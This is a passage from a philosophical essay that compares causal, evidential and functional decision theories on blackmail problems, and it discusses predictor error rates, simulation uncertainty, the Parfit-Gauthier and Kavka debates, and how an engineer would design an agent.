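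A program that cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own will fail to cooperate if the other program has one extra space. Bárász and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs, and Critch (2019) extended the result to programs with limited computing power. Oesterheld (2019) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability without checking the other program, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 1%, two of these programs simulate each other about 100 levels deep on average before stopping.

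Tennenholtz also proved that when programs read each other, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could secure against an opponent determined to hurt it. In the ransomware example, the gang gains $1,000 if the company pays and loses $500 if the company refuses. The gang can always secure $0 by attacking nobody, and the company can always limit its loss to $1,000 by paying.

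The two sides were racing to commit to different outcomes, and both outcomes meet this condition. The gang's program may leave alone a company whose program always refuses, or the company's program may pay a gang whose program always attacks. Readable code lets either side make a credible commitment, but it doesn't determine which side gives in.

### How you could know the error rate

Suppose a predictor has made n predictions and every one was right. If your case resembles the earlier ones, you can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. You would need about 3,000 correct predictions to establish a rate below 0.1%, and three million to get below one in a million.

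To confirm Bomb's error rate of 10^-24 by testing, you would need about 3 × 10^24 predictions. If the predictor tested all eight billion people on Earth once a second, that would take about twelve million years. You could only know such a rate by understanding how she makes her predictions, and you would have to be equally sure that you had understood it correctly.

In blackmail, the predictor's record also has to cover refusers, since r is the chance that a refuser gets a threat. If the blackmailer predicts well, refusers hardly ever receive letters, so nobody sees them refuse. You could ask people what they would do, but they might be wrong about themselves. In a proper test, the blackmailer would write down and seal his predictions, and real threats would then go to people chosen at random. To establish an error rate below 0.1%, you would need about 3,000 people to refuse, and with a threatened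 loss of $1,000,000 each, they would lose $3 billion together. Testing computer programs is much cheaper, because you can show a fake letter to a copy of the program.

A blackmailer's good record doesn't show that refusing protects you, because he may be going by something other than your policy. Suppose he has noticed that almost everyone in one town refuses, so he leaves the whole town alone and threatens people everywhere else. He might be right 99% of the time. But he would still threaten a refuser from another town, and he would leave alone someone from the refusing town who became a payer. To test whether refusing itself makes a difference, you would have to look at how he treats refusers who live among payers.

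These difficulties affect what you should believe when a letter or a note arrives. A commenter on Heighn's post raised a doubt about the note in Bomb, and the same doubt applies to every other part of the story.

Suppose you are certain to take Left and initially think there is a one in a million chance that the story is false, for example because a prankster made it up and leaves everyone the same note. You had a 10^-24 chance of reading the note if the story is true, but were bound to read it if the story is false. The odds that the story is false are therefore 10^-6 to 10^-24, or 10^18 to 1, which makes the note almost unbelievable to you. Someone certain to pay the $100 and take Right has no such reason for doubt, because they would almost certainly read the note even if the story were true.

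Whether taking Left is safe depends on which part of the story is false. You lose nothing by taking Left if there is no bomb, but it still kills you if the bomb is real and only the predictor's accuracy is made up. Suppose half of all false stories involve a real bomb, and you value your life at $10 million. Once you have read the note, taking Left has an expected cost of about $5 million, so a CDT or EDT agent pays the $100.

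Taking Left is still the better policy before you read anything. It costs 10^-6 × 0.5 × $10,000,000 = $5 on average, compared with $100 for taking Right. The two sides therefore still disagree even after allowing for doubt about the story. Almost all the danger in taking Left now comes from the one in a million chance that the story is false, so the predictor's error rate could be a billion times higher without noticeably changing the expected cost. Taking Right becomes the better policy once the chance of meeting a real bomb, whatever you would do, exceeds one in 100,000.

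A defender of the original case can answer that MacAskill stipulates that you are certain of the facts, which he is entitled to do. A principle such as Guaranteed Payoffs is supposed to hold for anyone who is certain of the outcomes, however they became certain, and an event with probability 10^-24 is still logically possible.

The stipulation makes your reaction to the case less trustworthy. No ordinary evidence could leave a person who would take Left certain of the story after reading the note, so you have to imagine a state of mind that nobody has been in. Without noticing, you may be assuming that a predictor who has just made a mistake was never as accurate as the story says, which makes taking Left seem crazy, or that there's no bomb, which makes it seem fine.

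The dispute also arises with less extreme numbers. If the blackmailer is wrong 1% of the time, and the chance that his story is false is still one in a million, a refuser who gets a letter should still think the story 10,000 times as likely to be true as false, so nobody has to stipulate certainty. With a demand of $1,000 and a threatened loss of $10,000, refusers lose $100 on average and payers lose $990. Yet a refuser who has received the letter can still save $9,000 by paying. The two averages conflict as they do in Bomb, but with figures that someone could come to know.

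### If you might be the simulation

A CDT agent that might be the blackmailer's simulation can pay or refuse, depending on the stakes and, as the comparison with counterfactual mugging showed, on what it expects itself to do.

Suppose again that the blackmailer runs one simulation of you and posts a real letter if the simulation pays, and that you care only about the real person's money. If you are sure that you pay, you are equally likely to be real or simulated. Paying costs the real person D either way, while refusing costs L only if you are real. The expected losses are D for paying and L/2 for refusing, so you have reason to pay whenever L is more than 2D.

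If you are sure that you refuse, you are almost certainly the simulation. You then have reason to refuse, because paying would send a letter to a real person who refuses it and loses L.

You might also be unsure. Let p be the probability you give to being someone who pays. The chance that you are the simulation is then 1/(1 + p), and working through the same comparison shows that paying is better when

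p > L / [2(L − D)]

With a demand of $1,000 and a loss of $10,000, a CDT agent has reason to pay if it thinks it is more than about 56% likely to pay, and reason to refuse if it thinks paying is less likely than that. As it reasons, it moves further toward whichever choice it first leaned toward. Agents that end up refusing do much better, but the theory gives no way for an agent that already expects to pay to become one that refuses.

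The argument for refusing is stronger if the blackmailer runs many simulations and gives up as soon as one of them refuses. With n simulations, an agent that expects to pay has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being real, so its expected loss from refusing is L/(n + 1). With the same stakes, ten simulations are enough to make even this agent refuse, but with a demand of $1 and a loss of $1,000,000, it would take a million simulations.

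None of this helps if the blackmailer predicts without simulating anyone, for example by proving something about your code or by knowing you well, because then there is no simulation that you could be. UDT and FDT agents don't rely on uncertainty about whether they are being simulated.

In 2026 a critic of FDT objected that he knows he isn't a simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulated algorithm isn't. If so, he is certain that the letter is real, and the argument gives him no reason to refuse.

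A commenter replied that if you can notice a difference between yourself and the simulation, and it changes what you do, then the simulation isn't a good predictor of you. This seems correct. Suppose your reasoning is "I am conscious, so I am real, so I should pay." An accurate simulation goes through the same steps and also pays, whether or not anything in it is conscious. You may well know that you are real, but if you treat that as a reason to pay, the blackmailer will see the simulation pay and write to you.

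The result would change if the simulation lacked consciousness and reasoned differently as a result. You could then follow the policy "pay if conscious, refuse otherwise". The simulation would refuse, so the blackmailer would leave you alone unless he made some other mistake, in which case you would pay. If he demanded $1,000, threatened $10,000 in damage, and made such mistakes 1% of the time, you would lose $10 on average, compared with $100 for a refuser and $990 for a payer. But his method would then be wrong about how you would respond to a real letter, so he wouldn't be the reliable predictor the story assumes.

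## Whether a good disposition makes the act rational

Decades before anyone proposed FDT, the philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier argued about whether it can be rational to ignore a threat when you know the other person will carry it out. They could agree on which disposition was best to have, but not on whether having it makes the resulting act rational. Critics of FDT such as MacAskill, Schwarz and omnizoid now disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the same question.

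### The bomb and the coconut

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people on a desert island who can't hide their dispositions from each other. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats. By repeatedly threatening to blow up the island, he makes the other his slave. The slave's only escape is to become someone who always ignores threats, and he manages it. The master can see the change, so he should stop making threats that would now kill them both. But in a careless moment, he threatens to set off the bomb unless the slave gives him a coconut.

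Parfit agrees that the slave was right to become a threat-ignorer, since this was very likely to free him. But he thinks it would be irrational for the slave to keep the coconut, knowing that he and his master will both die if he does. The slave is in much the same position as a refuser who has received a blackmail letter. Each had the better disposition to have, but is now in the rare case where it ruins him.

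Gauthier at first held that keeping the coconut would be rational. On the usual theory of self-interest, an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent. Gauthier instead counted an act as rational if it came from a disposition that had the best expected results for the agent.

### Gauthier's two farmers

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) defends this approach with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour or his reputation, so once he has been helped, returning the help would only leave him worse off. The neighbour knows this and is good at spotting insincerity, so he will help only if the first farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the help. A farmer who always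 chooses the best act knows that he wouldn't, so he can't give a sincere assurance, and both men harvest alone.

Gauthier concludes that this farmer is deliberating in the wrong way. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by how well our lives go if we use it, counting both the acts it makes possible and the acts it leads to. A farmer who compares whole courses of action can give the assurance and get the help. The farmer then has a reason to return it, because doing so is part of the best course he could have chosen. He would do even better by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he can't plan to do that, because a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it.

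Gauthier considers an objector, who he says might be Parfit. The objector thinks that returning the help is irrational, but that the farmer should convince himself it is rational. Gauthier admits that this position is formally consistent. He objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, since someone who deliberates rationally ends up worse off by his own standard. Gauthier thinks his own account largely avoids this problem. Parfit doesn't regard it as a defect. He says that people can reward irrationality, and that any good theory should accept that being irrational is sometimes in your interests.

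### Parfit's reply

Parfit argues that a useful disposition can produce irrational acts. He imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats are now pointless. Taking the drug is rational, but while insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does no good, since the robber watched him take the drug and needs no further proof that he is insane. On Gauthier's view, burning the manuscripts is still rational because it results from a disposition that was best for the man to have.

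This is a good objection to the claim that every act produced by a useful disposition is rational. It is less effective against UDT and FDT. A UDT agent compares policies, and the man would have a better policy if he could stay insane but leave the manuscripts alone. A refuser can't improve her policy in the same way, because a reliable blackmailer bases his decision on whether she would refuse. Parfit could still answer that her disposition protects her, rather than her refusal. By the time she refuses, the blackmailer has already made his prediction, and her refusal is just an unwelcome side effect of that disposition.

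Gauthier also argued that we would do better if we believed his theory. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection to this argument. If the usual theory of self-interest is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the usual theory is false, it doesn't matter that it recommends believing Gauthier's. Parfit adds that if a demon rewarded people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false.

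Kagan's objection also applies to Demski's point that a CDT agent would turn itself into a UDT agent. That point shows that a CDT agent has reason to want to be a UDT agent, but not that UDT is the correct account of rational choice.

Gauthier later revised his view because of cases like the coconut. On the revised view, acting on a disposition is rational only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. The slave can then rationally hand over the coconut, because acting on his disposition would kill him. The table applies this test to the main cases in the debate, assuming a blackmailer who is wrong 1% of the time, demands $1,000 and threatens a $10,000 loss.

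| Situation | Best act now | Gauthier's revised test | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| You see a million dollars in box B | take both boxes | take one | take one |
| Parfit's driver has brought you to the city | keep the money | pay | pay |
| The predictor woke you thirty years ago | keep your leg | cut it off | cut it off |
| Omega's coin has landed tails | refuse | refuse | pay |
| The blackmail letter has come | pay | pay | refuse |
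| You have read the note about the bomb | take Right | take Right | take Left |

In the cases of the boxes, the driver and the waking predictor, your disposition has already brought you more than you now have to give up. For example, the million dollars probably wouldn't be there if you were disposed to take both boxes. In the cases of Omega, the blackmailer and the bomb, your disposition has only made you worse off. A refuser who has received a letter is about to lose $10,000, but she would have lost only $1,000 as a payer. The revised test therefore matches Demski's distinction between all-upside and mixed-upside cases, and it doesn't support refusing a one-time blackmailer once his letter has come.

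In 1994, Gauthier proposed a similar test for assurances, that you should keep one if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never given it. If you offer $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100, provided the thing is worth that much to you. But you needn't keep a careless promise to meet someone tomorrow if you need the time to prepare for an important interview. Unlike his 1984 theory, Gauthier's 1994 theory did not count carrying out a failed threat as rational.

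Parfit thinks the revised test still gives too much weight to the past. Suppose the slave's disposition had once saved his life, and a rescue party that will soon free him has just landed. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so the test implies that he should keep the coconut and die. A refuser who has avoided twelve demands for $1,000 each is still ahead if she loses $10,000 by refusing the thirteenth, so the test implies that she should refuse, even though paying would save her $9,000 today.

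It is hard to see why past benefits should matter in this way. Gauthier could count only the benefits of having the disposition now, but Parfit points out that Gauthier would then lose his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps you while other people are deciding whether to deal with you. Once you have what you wanted from them, it may be better to lose the disposition long enough to break your promise in secret.

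### Retaliating after deterrence has failed

The same question comes up in nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. If the enemy attacked anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, and the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it.

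Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. An intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to, but the intention to retaliate can prevent a war without leading to any act. A disposition to refuse blackmailers works similarly, since it mostly protects a person without her having to refuse anyone.

Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good person couldn't form the intention, because you can't rationally intend to do something when you know you will have conclusive reasons not to do it. Making a pledge doesn't change this. A CDT agent that would be better off as a refuser likewise can't become one just by resolving to refuse, because it knows that paying will be the better act when the letter comes. It needs something that will change its later choice, such as a contract with a large penalty for paying. A UDT agent doesn't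 need a contract, because it will still think refusing is right when it has the letter. That makes UDT more useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the agent is right to refuse once it has the letter.

Gauthier argued that if a policy of deterrence is rational, the retaliation it requires must be rational too. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied that forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sided with Gauthier, holding that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

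Lewis considers officers who protect their country by becoming ready to commit a useless massacre. He says they were right to become ready but would be wrong to carry out the massacre, and he sees no need for a single verdict on them. On this view, a woman with a blackmail letter may have been wise to become someone who refuses to pay, even though refusing now may be a terrible choice.

Lewis doubted that real nuclear deterrence was paradoxical. After an attack, a commander couldn't know that retaliating was useless, because it might disarm the enemy or stop the war. Victims of real blackmail are often similarly uncertain, because the blackmailer may be bluffing. If he demands $1,000 and threatens a $10,000 loss, refusing is the best act as well as a good policy if the chance that he will carry out the threat is below 10%. The dispute about rationality arises only when the victim is fairly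 sure that he will.

### The letter has already come

Schwarz gives the simplest reason to pay: "You are being blackmailed." You have already received the letter, so you can only choose whether to pay. He therefore doesn't see why it matters that people who refuse are less likely to get one.

One reply is that a blackmailer who models people's reasoning has already predicted whom this argument for paying would persuade, and will probably send them threatening letters. This explains why payers receive threats, but not what someone who has already received one would gain by refusing.

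You can also answer that the objection proves too much, since it implies that a selfish passenger whom Parfit's driver has already rescued should keep the $1,000. Defenders of CDT generally accept this. Their position seems consistent, but people who think even a selfish passenger should pay will find it hard to accept.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption behind the objection. According to Schwarz, they judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. MacAskill thinks they have confused the best kind of agent to be with the rational thing to do. omnizoid made the same point to Alexander when they argued about the demon. One reader complained that limiting decision theory to acts makes the critics right by definition.

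The reader has a point, since the definition alone doesn't show that a wise decision is one with the highest act expected utility. But the two sides disagree about more than the word "rational". Even if both stopped using it, they would still give different advice to someone who had just opened the letter.

### Richer on average, poorer with a letter

The most popular argument for refusing is that refusers end up richer. Against the blackmailer who is wrong 1% of the time, for example, payers lose $990 on average and refusers lose $100. omnizoid accepts this kind of arithmetic. When Alexander asked whether following Yudkowsky's theory would yield more utility over a long life of such encounters, omnizoid agreed that it would if Newcomb's problem and similar cases came up often.

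Whether a disposition benefits you depends on which problems you are likely to face. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon offers you a visible $1,000 and an opaque box, which she has filled with a million dollars only if she thinks you would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so two-boxers usually leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000. If the predictors in both problems are right 99% of the time, being a one-boxer gains you $979,000 on average in Newcomb's problem and costs you $980,000 in the Revenge. One-boxers therefore do better on average only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more common than the Revenge.

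A commenter replied that people often judge your character before deciding whether to trust you, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons who take revenge are rare. Schwarz answered that FDT's advantage in everyday life may depend on measuring utility only in money or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity and each other, so they may have ordinary reasons to cooperate. The commenter's point seems stronger for blackmail, because extortionists who look for likely payers certainly exist, and it's hard to think of anyone who would reward people for being easy to blackmail.

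Schwarz points out that even if refusers are richer on average, the result depends on how you measure success. Among people who have received a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $10,000, so someone facing the choice does far better by paying.

But comparing only people who received letters can't settle the question by itself. As the termite case showed, payers in that group can do better even when paying achieves nothing. To use the comparison against people who refuse the blackmailer, a defender of CDT has to add that paying him causes the better result. That is true, but it is what CDT already counts as a reason. Similarly, defenders of FDT who compare everyone the blackmailer considered assume that his earlier decision to leave someone alone should count in favour of refusing now.

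Each theory therefore wins by its own standard. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

A fairer test might be whether an agent that follows a theory would want to keep following it. Before the blackmailer makes his prediction, a CDT agent would pay up to $890, the difference between the two average losses, to become a refuser. A UDT agent wouldn't pay anything to become a payer. Gauthier would count this in favour of UDT.

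The difference is real, but a bad theory can also pass this test. If an old book forbids its followers to abandon it, someone who does whatever the book says will never abandon it, however bad its other advice is. Defenders of UDT still have to explain why wanting to keep a theory is evidence that its recommendations are rational, and Parfit would deny that it is.

### Resolving to refuse and then paying

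Given what "disposition" means, someone who would pay on receiving the letter was never disposed to refuse. This is the usual answer to anyone who thinks refusing is good as a policy but bad once the letter has come, and so hopes to be a refuser until then and pay if a letter arrives.

Parfit considers a similar claim about promises, that people who can suspend their trustworthiness were never really trustworthy. He thinks this is irrelevant to Gauthier's argument, because all that matters there is whether they appeared trustworthy. You can sincerely intend to keep a promise, convince everyone, and later change your mind. That works when other people can see only your present intentions, as with the farmer's neighbour, but a blackmailer who predicts your final choice will foresee the change of mind and send you a letter.

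You therefore can't plan to have a refuser's protection and then pay. But that gives someone who already has the letter no reason to refuse. She would rather lose $1,000 and learn that the blackmailer was right about her than lose $10,000 and learn that she was one of his rare mistakes.

Gauthier might defend her refusal by saying that her disposition is too strong to overcome, so she can't pay and it can't be irrational not to. Parfit rejects this kind of defence because you could have acted differently, in the relevant sense, if only your own desires and dispositions stopped you. Otherwise, if everything we do has prior causes, every act would be rational. The strength of her disposition may excuse her from some criticism, but it can't show that her choice was good.

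### Theories based on binding

Some philosophers try to keep the benefits of refusing without adopting FDT. They start from *binding*, which means making your future self carry out a plan without deciding again. Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents could do this. If you knew about Newcomb's problem before the prediction, you should bind yourself to take one box. You would later take it because you were carrying out the earlier plan, without making a new decision.

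On this view, a CDT agent who bound herself before the blackmailer's prediction refuses when the letter comes. She no longer makes a decision at that point, so her refusal isn't a rational decision. If she never bound herself, she should pay. This fits Lewis's separation of the two acts, but it doesn't help someone who first thinks about blackmail when she gets the letter.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2011 that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz reports that Spohn endorses binding yourself to do so even if you don't know that you'll ever face the problem. If you extend this to blackmail, you should bind yourself now to refuse, in general, blackmailers who can reliably predict you. You would then refuse even a letter you had never expected, provided you bound yourself before the blackmailer made his prediction.

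Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory doesn't require you to have bound yourself. As Schwarz explains it, you choose an act by asking whether agents who do well are disposed to choose it. A refuser who is threatened should refuse if "agents who do well" means those who do best among everyone the blackmailer considered, but she should pay if it means those who do best after receiving a letter. A critic can therefore raise the same question about how to measure success.

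As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) you do roughly what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do at the beginning of your life, before anyone had made predictions about you. You needn't have actually bound yourself. So someone who receives a letter refuses to pay if r/q was less than D/L by the probabilities she had at the beginning. Unlike an FDT agent, she doesn't have to imagine her decision procedure returning something it doesn't return.

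This theory comes closest to UDT, and it raises the same question about which prior to use. Few people had any view about blackmailers at the beginning of their lives. The demon who creates only people who would cut off their legs causes a further problem. He makes his prediction before your life begins, so you could never have bound yourself beforehand. The summary leaves this case open, and the theory's answer depends on how you fill it in.

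Someone who refuses under any of these theories loses the same $10,000. The theories differ on whether she must have bound herself beforehand and whether her refusal counts as a choice. Under Meacham's and Fisher's theories, refusing is the right choice, so Parfit's objection applies to them as it does to FDT. It doesn't apply to a CDT agent who has bound herself, since nobody claims that her refusal, considered on its own, is rational.

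### Building an agent and advising one

Much of this disagreement disappears if you ask how to build an agent. Alexander found it easier to decide whether to program an AI to keep its bargains with beings that predict it, and he answered yes. omnizoid said that everyone would program an AI to take one box if it was going to face Newcomb's problem often. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should choose for an agent meant to gain the most utility over its lifetime.

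An engineer who expects her program to face only the blackmailer with a 1% error rate can compare the average loss of a program that pays with that of one that refuses, and build the one that refuses. She doesn't need to decide whether refusing would be rational if the program ever got a letter. She also avoids Kavka's problem about forming the intention, because she can write the refusal into the code.

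The engineer still has to estimate how well blackmailers will predict the program, how many will threaten it however it would respond, and what other predictors it will meet. A CDT engineer and a UDT engineer could agree on these estimates and build the same program, even if that program was a CDT agent too proud to pay.

Their agreement depends on the engineer finishing her work before the blackmailer makes his prediction. Suppose he has already predicted what she will build and sent his letter, and she must now write the program that will answer it. A CDT engineer would write a program that pays in response to this letter but refuses later ones, because her program can influence only later blackmailers. A UDT engineer would write one that refuses this letter too, if the blackmailer predicts engineers reliably enough.

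Advising a friend who has already received a blackmail letter is like writing the program after the letter arrives. Last year, both sides would have told her to become someone who refuses to pay, if she could, but they disagree about whether she should pay now.
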